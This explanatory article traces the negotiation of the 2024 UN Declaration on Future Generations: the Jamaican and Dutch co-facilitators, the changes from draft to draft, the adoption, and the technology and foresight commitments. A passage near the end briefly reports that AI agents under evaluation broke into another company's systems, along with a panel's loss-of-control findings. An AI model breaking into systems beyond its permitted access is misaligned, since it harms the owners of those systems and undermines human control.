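# Jamaica and the Netherlands as co-facilitators of the UN Declaration on Future Generations

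## What is the Declaration on Future Generations, and who led its negotiation?

The Declaration on Future Generations is a short political text in which UN member states promise to take account of people not yet born when they make decisions today. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is Annex II of the Pact for the Future, the summit's main outcome, and is part of the same resolution, 79/1. The ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands led the talks on the Declaration. Germany and Namibia led the talks on the Pact, and Sweden and Zambia led those on Annex I, the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence.

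### Structure and legal status

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) has an unnumbered preamble, followed by guiding principles, commitments and actions in 32 numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, heads of state and government define future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist" and that will inherit the planet. This definition excludes today's children, whom the Declaration describes as "agents of change" that governments should involve, together with older people, for the sake of those who come later. The Declaration refers throughout to the needs and interests of future generations but does not ascribe rights to them as a group.

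Paragraphs 1 to 10 set out the guiding principles, including peace and respect for international law, human rights, an end to poverty passed from parents to children, a healthy environment, gender equality and an effective multilateral system. Paragraphs 11 to 23 contain thirteen commitments, most of them on a single policy field such as Indigenous Peoples, the return of cultural property, climate and environment, new technologies, migration, education or health. Paragraphs 24 to 32 are about method. In them, governments undertake to use strategic foresight (the structured study of possible futures to test present decisions), promote forward-looking impact assessments, and encourage measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product. Paragraph 32 deals with follow-up, including a proposed Special Envoy for Future Generations. Yoka Brandt, the Dutch ambassador who co-led the talks,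 spoke of 11 actions in *The Declaration on Future Generations is an absolute novelty*, an interview with the UN's regional information centre in Brussels (UNRIC). Her count matches paragraphs 24 to 32 if the three follow-up items in paragraph 32 are counted separately.

The Declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and ratifying it, but the Declaration has no ratification clause or date of entry into force. The General Assembly adopted it as a resolution, and under the UN Charter the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states. Governments "pledge" the commitments and promise to carry them out in line with their own constitutional frameworks. Some paragraphs touch on duties that already bind states under older instruments, such as the Charter or human rights treaties.

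The text's weight is political. Heads of state and government issued it in their own name, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and both annexes by consensus, according to Global Policy Forum's *Down to the wire* (2024). Brandt told UNRIC that so many countries had never before made such a commitment at the highest political level, and called this an absolute novelty for the UN. The UN's own page on the talks, *Declaration on Future Generations*, calls the idea "not new" and says states have made countless promises of the kind since the Charter. The two statements are compatible. The Charter of 1945 already speaks of saving "succeeding generations" from war, but a separate text on the subject, issued by leaders and listing things for governments to do, is new.

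### Origin

In 2020, for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, heads of state promised to work together for the common future of "present and coming generations". A year later, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. In it, he invited member states to consider specific steps to bring the interests of future generations into national and global decisions, and to combine those steps in a declaration.

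Guterres returned to the idea in March 2023 with a policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, one of 11 that worked out proposals from the report. Guy Ryder, the UN Under-Secretary-General who presented the brief to governments that spring, stressed three proposals, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations Summary of dialogues*:

- a Declaration on Future Generations;
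- a Special Envoy for Future Generations;
- an intergovernmental forum, subordinate to the General Assembly, to oversee how states carry out the Declaration.

Only the first proposal was adopted in full. In the final text, member states "take note of" the proposed envoy, which is UN wording for acknowledging a proposal without endorsing it. The text does not mention the forum.

In decision 77/568, the Assembly tied the Declaration to the Summit of the Future by making it an annex to the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed". This also put the Declaration on the same schedule as the Pact.

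### What co-facilitators can and cannot do

The 193 governments in the UN General Assembly cannot draft a text together from scratch, so the Assembly's President appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run consultations and produce a draft for the other governments. The President, who serves for one year, has the right to choose the ambassadors.

The co-facilitators' main power is drafting the text. Jamaica and the Netherlands wrote the zero draft of March 2024, the first negotiating text, from positions that governments had sent in that February, according to their covering letter (United Nations, 2024). They decided which positions to include and how to word them. They also set the timetable, and in July 2024 they chose to hold back the third revision until it matched the parallel talks on the Pact. They could also try to close the negotiation. On 13 August Brandt and Wallace (2024)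 placed the third revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected within three days.

How much power this amounts to is disputed. Global Policy Forum reported that Russia complained at the Summit that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations" on the Pact, and that its coordinators had put in from the very beginning what others dictated to them. Germany and Namibia coordinated the Pact. The charge fits the Declaration poorly, because governments had sent in written positions before a draft existed and were able to stop the text in August.

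That episode also shows the limit of the role, because co-facilitators cannot decide anything. Several delegations broke silence on 20 paragraphs, according to *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes Talks Continue* (2024), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation that follows UN talks. On 9 September the co-facilitators circulated a final revised text and conceded that several paragraphs still lacked consensus. They could not overrule the objectors. Dennis Francis, then President of the Assembly, passed the text to his successor, Philemon Yang, to finish. On 20 September the Assembly's President sent states the version they would adopt. In his cover letter, published by the United Nations (2024), he thanked all six ambassadors for leading the talks.

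### The ambassadors

The process began in June 2022, when the President of the Assembly's 76th session appointed the UN ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji as co-facilitators. Their mandate ended with that session, and they received a new one in October 2022. In March 2023 Fiji's ambassador left New York and Jamaica's took over, according to the co-facilitators' UN *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*. Francis reappointed the Dutch and Jamaican ambassadors on 10 October 2023 for the session in which the negotiation took place. In a letter to all missions that December, Francis (2023) named them as Yoka Brandt and Brian Wallace.

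Brandt came to New York in September 2020, when the United Nations published *New Permanent Representative of Netherlands Presents Credentials* (2020). According to that notice, Brandt was previously Secretary-General of the Dutch foreign ministry, from 2016, and deputy executive director of UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, from 2012 to 2016. Earlier posts included four years as the ministry's director-general for international cooperation and ambassadorships in Eritrea and Uganda.

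Wallace, a lawyer, has been Jamaica's ambassador since September 2021. The United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Jamaica Presents Credentials* lists a term in Jamaica's Senate from 1998 to 2002, private legal practice, two years as a legal adviser to prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, and posts in the UN's internal justice system, where Wallace reviewed more than 400 contested management decisions. Immediately before the New York posting, Wallace directed a Jamaican firm in tourism, property and construction.

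Some accounts wrongly name Lise Gregoire-van Haaren as the Dutch negotiator. She presented her credentials as ambassador to the UN on 7 October 2024, 15 days after the Assembly had adopted the Declaration, according to a list of permanent representatives from the United Nations (2026). Until August 2024 she was director for European Union affairs at the foreign ministry in The Hague, according to her Dutch government biography, Netherlands and You's *Permanent Representative*. She had also been deputy ambassador to the UN from 2016 to 2019, years before the process began. In Netherlands and You's *We can’t solve the problems of the world on our own* (2024), an interview from her first weeks as ambassador, she credited the Kingdom of the Netherlands with the Declaration and claimed no personal part in it.

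There is slight doubt about who signed the co-facilitators' letter of 9 September 2024 for the Netherlands. IISD attributed the letter to the co-facilitators without naming them, and *Declaration on Future Generations*, written that month by the analyst Javier Surasky (2024), referred only to the permanent representatives of the Netherlands and Jamaica. But Brandt signed the letter of 13 August, and UNRIC reported that she had been due to leave and stayed a few weeks longer because of the Summit, so she almost certainly signed the September letter too. The error probably comes from the UN habit of naming offices instead of people. Anyone who looks up the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands today finds Gregoire-van Haaren, who was still in the post in November 2026, as Wallace was in Jamaica's.

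### Preparatory work before the first draft

The first pair of co-facilitators had one summer to work on the declaration. On 9 September 2022, days before their session of the General Assembly closed, they delivered an elements paper, the UN's term for an outline of what a text might contain.

The Jamaican and Dutch missions then held three dialogues between governments and outside experts, from 14 March to 11 April 2023. The first was about countries and institutions that already plan for the long term. Alize Le Roux of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa presented forecasts for each of Africa's 54 states, comparing its path under current policies with its path if the African Union's long-term plan, Agenda 2063, succeeds. Laura Sofia Castro, who works in Colombia for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, described randomised trials and other tools that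 give governments quick, cheap evidence for policy decisions.

Castro's organisation embeds labs in units of government to make evidence-based decisions and foresight a routine part of officials' work. Ana Graça, the UN's resident coordinator in Cabo Verde, and a colleague described a workshop that started from the country's desired position in 2030 and worked backwards to the risks along the way. Raimundas Lopata chaired a Lithuanian parliamentary committee that works on a national strategy for 2050. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, argued that a commissioner who champions and coordinates the work across government is crucial.

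Governments asked how to apply national examples like these globally, and what a UN declaration could add. In their answers, experts repeatedly raised accountability. In the second dialogue, Catarina Zuzarte Tully of the School of International Futures, which promotes foresight, called for a standing forum where states would learn from each other and review the effect of all policies on later generations. Cecil Abungu of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk drew on research into Indigenous communities in Africa that put the interests of future generations ahead of their own, and stressed legal commitments and ethical codes. Jacob Ellis, a speaker in the third dialogue, wanted long-term binding commitments. Despite these calls, the Declaration is not binding and does not create a forum.

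Some of the governments' doubts help to explain why. They asked whether the institutions in Guterres's brief would replicate existing practices, and even those who liked the envoy and the forum wanted clearer mandates. Nudhara Yusuf, one of the youth experts in the third dialogue, argued that a forum would reduce duplication, because countries and UN bodies are more likely to repeat each other's work when nothing exists to coordinate them. Another concern was that attention to future generations might take resources from people alive now. Participants replied that the duty is mostly one of restraint, meeting present needs without harming later people's ability to enjoy their rights. This answers the objection where the interests of present and future people coincide, but is less helpful where protecting later people requires sacrifices today. How to handle risk and uncertainty over long periods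 also remained unresolved.

Yusuf also warned against treating young people and future generations as the same group, because doing so gives today's youth a responsibility that all living generations share. The adopted definition follows that distinction. Her call for states to recognise the rights of future generations did not succeed. The two missions wrote the United Nations summary of these exchanges and named no government in it, so it gives little indication of how widely states held any of these views.

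On 27 June 2023 Brandt and Wallace sent a draft issues paper for a consultation on 12 July. In their covering letter (United Nations, 2023), they repeated four working assumptions. The Declaration would be a starting point, with periodic follow-up. Concern for future generations should underlie all policy, so the text should not list priority areas. The text should be short, with principles and practical steps. It should also speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, while helping governments think past that date.

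The second assumption did not hold. The thirteen commitments in the adopted text are mostly a list of policy areas, and they come between the principles and the actions, the two parts Brandt and Wallace had planned. Even so, Brandt told UNRIC that she was proud to have delivered the short document with clear actions that many outside groups had asked for.

The issues paper contained nine guiding principles, and most of them are recognisable among the ten in the final Declaration. The principle on the "multiplier effect" of present conduct moved to the preamble, and the one on investment in preparing for global shocks became an action (paragraph 27). The principle on peace lost an explicit reference to state sovereignty and territorial integrity. Principles were added on disability, on racism and on solidarity between generations, with a mention of families. In the paper, the co-facilitators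 also recommended that negotiations wait until after the summit on the Sustainable Development Goals in September 2023, because governments had asked for more time.

In a letter of 20 December 2023 (United Nations, 2023), Brandt and Wallace scheduled the last round of preparation, online consultations with groups outside government, for 15 and 16 January 2024. They set aside three hours for youth and Indigenous groups, two for civil society and academia, an hour and a half for UN agencies and one hour for business. Speakers were to address the principles behind the Declaration, the practical steps needed at the global level, and what the Summit should achieve. Written proposals were due by 22 January, in time for governments to draw on them in the positions they sent to the co-facilitators in February.

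## How did the text change between the first draft and adoption?

Brandt and Wallace planned to finish the text in about three months. Their timetable, which the United Nations published with the zero draft on 26 March 2024, included three-hour readings on 14 May, 10 June and 26 June, and a possible fourth reading in July. They planned to issue Rev.3 on 17 June, but it came out eight weeks late, on 13 August, and governments were still changing the text in September.

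### Spring and summer readings

The first reading took two sessions, on 14 and 17 May, and Brandt and Wallace issued Rev.1 on 31 May. On 10 and 14 June governments went through Rev.1 paragraph by paragraph but reached only paragraph 14, on the environment. In a letter of 19 June, published by the United Nations (2024), the co-facilitators added three sessions and limited speakers to two minutes per paragraph, or four for those speaking for a group. Rev.2 followed on 2 July. In their covering letter, Brandt and Wallace (2024) invited ambassadors to a meeting on 8 July about priorities and strategic questions, and scheduled further readings for 9 and 19 July.

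Several delegations asked what the co-facilitators meant by an "intergenerational multiplier effect", the idea that the effects of present conduct grow from one generation to the next. Brandt and Wallace circulated an explanation and kept the phrase, but in Rev.3 they cut the claim that today's conduct will affect future generations "exponentially".

The co-facilitators described their method in a note with Rev.1. According to IISD, they moved the text towards standard UN wording, looked first for areas of clear consensus, and left out new proposals on matters that governments were already negotiating in detail for the Pact or the Global Digital Compact. Leaving out these proposals kept the Declaration short but excluded much of what governments were arguing about most.

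### From "rights" to "needs and interests"

The rights of future generations disappeared from the text in stages. The co-facilitators' 2023 United Nations issues paper referred only to preserving future generations' "ability" to enjoy human rights. The *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* went further. Under it, states would guarantee the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity and to the highest standard of health. A third passage in the draft, on partnerships with groups outside government, referred to the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations.

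The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* changed the right to thrive to an "ability" to thrive and kept only "needs and interests" in the passage on partnerships. Future generations would still enjoy "the same right" to health. The *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* changed "ability" to "opportunity", and states would now ensure it instead of guaranteeing it. The right to health still belonged explicitly to future generations.

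The United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* would have states protect "the right" to health, without specifying who held it, to promote well-being for present and future generations. Surasky called the changes to the health paragraph purely formal, but they removed the last right that any draft had given to future generations. The wording remained in paragraphs 3 and 23 of the adopted Declaration.

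Brandt and Wallace did not say in their letters which governments wanted the change. Their preference for standard UN wording may partly explain the change. Since the Brundtland report of 1987, the UN has defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own.

The wording matters because a right gives its holder a claim and places a duty on someone else. A government can weigh the interests of future people against a budget or an election promise, but it needs a much stronger reason to override a right. Although "rights" in a non-binding declaration would not have let anyone sue, it would have given lawyers and later negotiators a text in which heads of state accepted that unborn people have rights.

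The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, which Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues drafted and a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, make the fullest legal case for the word "rights". They argue that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main human rights covenants protect all members of the human family, with no limit in time. On this view, future people will have rights once they exist, and present conduct can make it impossible to honour those rights. For example, someone who buries poison that injures a child fifty years later has wronged that child, even though the child was not alive at the time.

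Guidance for the UN system from UNSCEB (2024), the board of the heads of UN agencies, had already used similar language, describing future generations as people of all ages whose "needs and rights" deserve consideration. According to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, the Declaration defines future generations exactly as the Maastricht Principles do. Governments therefore accepted the experts' definition but not their claim that future generations have rights.

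One philosophical argument against the word "rights" is that people who do not exist cannot hold them, and that present policy affects which people will exist at all. If a different energy policy leads different couples to meet, the people born under the worse policy would never have lived under the better one, so it is hard to say that the worse policy harmed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Defenders of rights answer that a right to health sets a minimum standard for whoever is born, and that a government can breach it without making anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. This reply works for basic rights, but less well for a right "to thrive in prosperity", which has no obvious minimum.

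Another difficulty is that future generations may include infinitely many people, as UNSCEB itself noted, and it is unclear how a government could balance so many people's rights against those of its present citizens.

In *Against Future Generations* (2022), the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys objected on political grounds that appeals to the unborn can distract from people whom climate change already harms and from those responsible. In a 2023 reply, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who helped draft the Maastricht Principles, and two co-authors defended the idea of future generations, partly by arguing that many Indigenous and non-Western traditions link care for descendants with justice today. Humphreys's objection applies to any declaration on the subject, including one about needs and interests, so it does little to explain why governments preferred those words to "rights".

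### The broken silence

Delegations had broken silence on Rev.3, meaning they had objected to the draft, by 16 August, and the co-facilitators gave details on 21 August, according to the UN's page on the talks. *The UN Silence Has Been Broken!* (Roguski, 2024), a post by an activist, reproduces the co-facilitators' list of disputed paragraphs: three in the preamble, four guiding principles, ten of the thirteen commitments and three actions. Delegations had also objected to the sentence that introduces the principles.

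The co-facilitators did not name the objectors in that message. Surasky's *Broken Silence* names the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries. His account calls for some caution because he calls Brandt the British ambassador and includes a paragraph on education that is not on the co-facilitators' list.

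According to Surasky, delegations objected even to a preamble paragraph that only reaffirmed the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and existing obligations under international law. He thought the obstacles on health were universal coverage and its possible effect on drug patents. On human rights, Rev.3 had added a "right to development", which developing countries have long sought and some richer states resist. Surasky concluded that governments were mostly repeating old arguments that had little to do with future generations.

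The co-facilitators then consulted the objectors and sent out their last text on 9 September. A comparison of their August list with Surasky's account of the new text shows that they rewrote six of the 20 disputed paragraphs and left the other 14 unchanged. But they reported remaining concerns from only two delegations, which no source identifies. One was concerned about the paragraphs on families and on peace and nuclear weapons, and the other about those on past tragedies and migration. Most objectors had apparently dropped their objections, or pursued them in the Pact instead, without getting new wording in the Declaration.

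Brandt and Wallace also warned that the talks on the Pact could still affect the paragraphs on nuclear weapons, cultural property and climate. IISD reported that Francis left the text for Yang to finish for this reason. On 13 September Yang (2024) circulated a revised Pact under a silence procedure that ran until 16 September. Yang then met governments for several days before sending out the final texts.

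### What changed after the co-facilitators' last text

The table compares the last three versions on the points in dispute. The wording of the 9 September version comes from Surasky, whose quotations may not be exact. Paragraph numbers follow the adopted text and are 11 lower than in Rev.3 because the final preamble is unnumbered.

| Subject | Rev.3 (13 August) | Co-facilitators' last text (9 September) | Adopted text (22 September) |
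|---|---|---|---|
| Families (4) | Recognise their role in sustainable development | Unchanged | Adds "family-friendly and family-oriented policies" |
| Nuclear weapons (11) | Seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons" | "Steadfastly" advance efforts towards a world free of them | No mention |
| Past tragedies (14) | Acknowledge, address and remedy them | Unchanged | Acknowledge, address and take "effective measures to remedy" them |
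| Cultural property (15) | Strengthen cooperation on restitution | Adds references to conventions and national law | Encourage stronger cooperation on "return or restitution"; no reference to national law |
| Climate (18) | Prioritise urgent action on climate and environment | Prioritise the environment; reaffirm the importance of faster climate action | Adds states' "respective capabilities" and national circumstances |
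| Migration (21) | Expand pathways for regular migration | Improve their availability and flexibility | Enhance and diversify their availability and flexibility |

All four paragraphs on which the two delegations had held out changed again after 9 September. The largest change was the removal of the reference to nuclear weapons. Brandt and Wallace had introduced the subject in Rev.3 and strengthened the wording in September, but in the text the United Nations adopted, states promise only to promote peace and security and to resolve conflicts peacefully. The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records that Egypt expressed "immense regret" at the deletion in a debate on 7 October. In the same debate, Japan pointed out that states had recommitted in the Pact to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. South Africa called these weapons an existential threat to future generations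 and blamed the nuclear-armed states for the weakness of the Pact's passage on them.

The clause on past tragedies grew during the summer before states softened it. The zero draft did not mention the subject. In Rev.1 states would acknowledge such tragedies, and from Rev.2 they would also address and remedy them. Surasky linked the objections to former colonies' claims for reparations. The final wording commits governments to measures aimed at a remedy, which is slightly weaker than a commitment to remedy the wrong itself. The United Kingdom told the UN General Assembly in October that the Declaration could not impose liability on anyone or affect the principle against applying international law retrospectively. The British delegate did not mention this clause, but the point applies most obviously to it.

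In September, the co-facilitators tied the restitution of cultural property to national legislation, which in some countries restricts what public museums can give back. Surasky thought their changes that month had strengthened the clause, but this condition makes that doubtful. The adopted clause does not have the condition. It also lists objects, from monuments to manuscripts, and strongly encourages private bodies to take part. However, states now only encourage cooperation, and only "as appropriate". Egypt called the language on restitution mild, though its delegate was speaking about the Pact.

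States disagree over whether UN texts should recognise one model of family or several. The subject first appeared in Rev.1. In October Iran insisted on "the family" as the natural unit of society, while the European Union said that various forms of family exist. States kept the plural "families", but added a reference to family-friendly and family-oriented policies. Australia and Canada regretted that the text omitted sexual and reproductive health and rights.

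The final wording on migration is close to an objective in the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, a non-binding UN agreement of 2018. Austria had abstained on that agreement, and Hungary had never endorsed it. Austria said the migration paragraph conflicted with its national position but joined the consensus. Hungary dissociated itself from the paragraph and questioned the assumption that migrants necessarily contribute to sustainable development.

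The climate clause had become much weaker before September. In the zero draft, states would "guarantee climate justice". In Rev.1 they would only note the importance of the concept, and in Rev.2 they would note its importance "for some", a phrase that remains in the adopted text. Developing countries gained a reference in Rev.3 to common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, all states must protect the environment, but richer ones should carry more of the burden. The late addition about capabilities and national circumstances matches the wording of the Paris Agreement.

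Yang's version also differs from the co-facilitators' last text. Brandt and Wallace had restored Indigenous Peoples' right to take part in decisions that affect them, and the adopted clause qualifies that right with the words "as determined by law". Yang's version also changes "full and effective" participation by women to "full, equal and meaningful".

### Complaints about the process

Critics complained that the negotiation was closed and that the result was weak. Surasky, in *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, reported that the Summit talks had been described as the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years, but did not say by whom. In October, Pakistan spoke for a group of 16 like-minded states, including China, Egypt, Iran and Russia. The group had wanted to negotiate line by line, and said that having co-facilitators write successive drafts should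 not set a precedent. South Africa disagreed, calling the negotiations intensive and transparent, with a chance for everyone to express their views.

Both descriptions are partly true. Governments had 11 sessions on the Declaration between May and July, according to the co-facilitators' timetables, and went through the text paragraph by paragraph in several of them. But delegations commented on a draft that Brandt and Wallace then rewrote, rather than settling the wording together in the room. Groups outside government had less access once drafting began. Brandt and Wallace invited them to a two-hour online briefing on 12 June.

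The complaint about weakness is harder to dismiss. Surasky counted 12 commitments in Rev.1 and thought only one, on solidarity and dialogue between generations, was both new and focused on future generations. He found no answer to difficult questions such as how to act without knowing what later people will want, who should represent them, and how to share costs between them and people alive now. He also objected that Rev.1 did not mention justice between generations. The preamble mentions it from Rev.2 onwards, but only in an observation that many legal systems, cultures and religions seek to promote it. None of the later drafts answers his other questions.

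Some in civil society were much happier with the outcome. An interviewee in CIVICUS Lens' *Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration on Future Generations* called the Declaration a "tremendous victory", thanked the co-facilitators, and said that human rights had also begun as words on paper.

### Adoption

Yang put the Pact and both annexes to the Assembly as a single draft resolution on the morning of 22 September. Russia then introduced an amendment on behalf of Belarus, Nicaragua and itself, according to the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). The amendment would have added the principle that the UN may not intervene in states' internal affairs, and stressed that decisions at the UN belong to governments. The Russian delegate argued that the Assembly had broken its own rule that states agree the text by consensus before the Summit.

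The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, a motion that sets a proposal aside without a vote on its content. Mexico supported the motion and said no one had raised the amendment during the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that its substance had come up and that others had ignored it. The Assembly adopted the motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against, and China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

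Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the resolution. Nobody called for a vote, and the Declaration passed with the rest of the package. Not every government supported it, however. On 7 October Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and both annexes. Russia distanced itself from the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, but told the UN General Assembly that it was ready to work on the Declaration "in its entirety", and cited it as proof that consensus at the UN was still possible.

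## What does the Declaration commit states to on long-term risks and new technology?

Eight of the Declaration's 32 paragraphs concern long-term risks or technology. Paragraphs 6 and 19 cover technology. Paragraphs 24 and 26 to 28 cover how governments plan, assess policies and prepare for shocks, and paragraphs 30 and 31 cover how the UN supports them and organises its own work. Most of these commitments are about how states work, and a government can meet much of what they require with things it already does.

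### Technology

Paragraph 6 of the adopted text contains a principle but sets no task. In it, states treat promoting the "responsible and ethical use" of science, technology and innovation as necessary for an open, fair and inclusive environment for research and digital cooperation. In paragraph 19, governments pledge to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and to mitigate the risks through effective, inclusive and equitable governance. The rest of that paragraph is about access: bridging digital divides, building scientific capacity, and transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse. To meet this pledge, a government would need some rules that reduce the risks of new technologies and some cooperation with poorer countries, and many could already point to both.

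Brandt and Wallace's zero draft included more on safety than the adopted text. Its principle was that "safe, secure and trustworthy technology and innovation" are necessary for digital transformation. States would mitigate risks "in a constructive and safe manner" through governance "at the global and regional levels", as outlined in the Pact and the Global Digital Compact. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators added "ethical" to "safe, secure and trustworthy". In Rev.2 they kept this wording but marked both paragraphs as placeholders, probably because governments were still negotiating the same subject for the Compact. The final wording appeared in Rev.3, and states adopted it unchanged.

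The most important loss is the word "safe". Developers have to build safety, security and trustworthiness into a technology, while responsible use is mainly up to whoever has the finished product. Even a careful user can do little about a product that is dangerous by design. The old phrase was also the closest any draft came to naming artificial intelligence. Five days before the zero draft, the General Assembly adopted a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in its title.

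Global governance also became less prominent. "At all levels" includes the global level, but a government that prefers national rules can now emphasise them. Surasky had called the reference to the Compact the only link between the Pact's two annexes, but it was removed. In return, the pledge now covers existing technologies as well as new ones and requires inclusive governance, and the principle mentions equity and solidarity. Developing countries also gained an explicit reference to the gap between them and developed countries, although states now promise to "bridge" the divide, whereas the zero draft used "eliminate".

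### Foresight, assessments and shocks

In paragraph 24, governments promise to use science, data, statistics and strategic foresight for long-term planning, and to carry out the institutional reforms needed for evidence-based decisions. Governance should become more "anticipatory", meaning that officials prepare for problems before they arrive. In a foresight exercise, officials typically imagine several different versions of, say, 2050 and check whether a planned policy would still work in each. A government could meet this commitment by setting up a foresight unit and requiring ministries to use its results, but states did not specify any particular reform.

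Some delegations wanted to know what such terms meant. The co-facilitators explained four of them at a reading on 1 July 2024, and Brandt and Wallace (2024) sent the explanation to all governments the next day. Surasky (2024), in *The Declaration on Future Generations*, an analysis of Rev.2, summarised their definitions:

- "Future-proofing" is anticipating possible challenges and preparing for them. Governments often use the term for climate change.
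- "Anticipatory and forward-looking" approaches use data to develop scenarios of the future, in order to build resilience and make development sustainable.
- A "future-oriented organizational culture" is about how an organisation considers its long-term prospects and goals.
- "Futures literacy", a concept from UNESCO, is the skill of imagining different futures in order to see the present in a new way and make better decisions.

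By then Brandt and Wallace had dropped the first term. The zero draft and Rev.1 referred to "future-proof" decision-making, but Rev.2, which they sent with the letter, referred only to "evidence-based" decision-making. The other terms remained in some form. The table shows how the main clauses on planning changed between March and September.

| Paragraph | Zero draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
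| 24, foresight | Reforms to "future-proof decision-making" | Reforms for "evidence-based decision-making" |
| 26, assessment | "Transforming" accounting systems; an approach that takes account of "indices beyond GDP" | "Strengthening" them; "encouraging the use of" such measures |
| 27, shocks | "Forecasting and foresight"; protection for vulnerable groups and countries | "Evidence-based planning and foresight"; protection for "the poorest and most vulnerable" |
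| 28, coordination | Ministries and agencies coordinate when developing, assessing and implementing policies | A "whole-of-government approach", which also covers evaluation |
| 30, UN support | Support for member states | Support only "upon their request" |
| 31, UN culture | "Adopting" a more future-oriented culture | "Fostering" one |

Paragraph 26 has the most practical content. It covers impact assessments (studies of a policy's likely effects before a decision is made), risk analysis, and measures of progress beyond gross domestic product. GDP counts what a country produces in a year but not what it uses up, so a government that sells off a forest looks richer. Governments undertake to develop only risk analysis themselves; they promise to promote the use of impact assessments and encourage the use of measures beyond GDP. The Rev.3 draft referred to "using" those measures, but states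 weakened this to "encouraging the use of" them before adoption.

In paragraph 27, governments commit to investing in their capacity to prepare for and respond to "future global shocks, crises and challenges". They should also use planning and foresight to avoid such events or reduce the damage, without placing a disproportionate burden on the poorest. This paragraph comes closest to what specialists mean by long-term risk. A government could apply it to a pandemic, a failure of the world food supply or an AI system out of human control, but states did not define a global shock or give any examples.

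In paragraph 28, states promise to coordinate on "policies that safeguard the needs and interests of future generations". Read literally, this covers a climate law but not a tax cut that leaves future generations with the debt. States probably did not intend this limit, since in paragraph 30 they want the UN to advise on the future impact of policies in general. But a ministry could still use the narrow reading to reduce its work.

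Paragraphs 30 and 31 set tasks for the UN. UN bodies should help states with foresight when asked, advise on the likely effects of policies on later generations, and train their own staff to think further ahead. The United Nations' *Paragraph 30*, a page of its progress tracker, lists three milestones: a survey of the UN's existing capacities by the end of 2025, and a training plan and the first technical cooperation with governments by March 2026. The technical cooperation had not started when the UN wrote the page. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* lists one milestone, a network of staff responsible for future generations with guidance for their work, due by June 2026.

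### What the Declaration leaves out

The Declaration does not mention artificial intelligence, or existential or catastrophic risk, the usual terms for threats to humanity's survival or to very large numbers of people. It also does not mention nuclear weapons, because states removed that clause in September 2024. States set no numerical target, no deadline for any commitment, and no test of whether a government has complied. The only date is for a general review in 2028. Surasky noted the missing deadlines in Rev.2 and contrasted them with the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations tracker's section on the Declaration covers only paragraphs 30, 31 and parts of 32, so it tracks the UN's own work and not what governments promised to do at home.

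Governments dealt with AI in the Compact instead, agreeing to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first dialogue was due to open in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 21 September its 40 members released a brief on an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The members found that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss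 of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Some states went further and called for binding AI safeguards in a discussion of the Pact that IISD reported on in 2026.

### An example: a Dutch ministry and a computing centre

The Netherlands is a favourable case for applying paragraph 26, because its officials already had similar tools before the Declaration. Brandt told UNRIC that the government had strengthened its impact assessments in 2022, and that officials must check new policies for effects here and now, in the future and in other countries. A Dutch ministry deciding whether to subsidise a large computing centre for AI, for example, would have to check for all three.

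The ministry would start with the Policy Compass, the compulsory procedure for developing national policy. Officials fill in a form from KCBR (2025), the government's centre of expertise on policy and regulation, setting out the problem, the aim, the options, the consequences of each option and the option they prefer. They have to describe possible consequences for future generations, future risks and uncertainties, and how they will monitor the policy. For the computing centre, they might write about demand on the electricity grid in 2050, or what happens to the site when the chips are obsolete.

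Since late 2025 the Compass has also referred officials to a guide with three further methods, according to *Kamervragen over noodzaak langetermijnbeleid*, a letter to parliament from the state secretary for the interior (Van der Burg, 2026). The generation scan is a quick check for effects on later generations. "The Future at the Table" includes their voice through participation. The generation test is a deeper analysis for proposals with significant effects between generations. Van der Burg gave large infrastructure projects as an example, so the computing centre would probably qualify.

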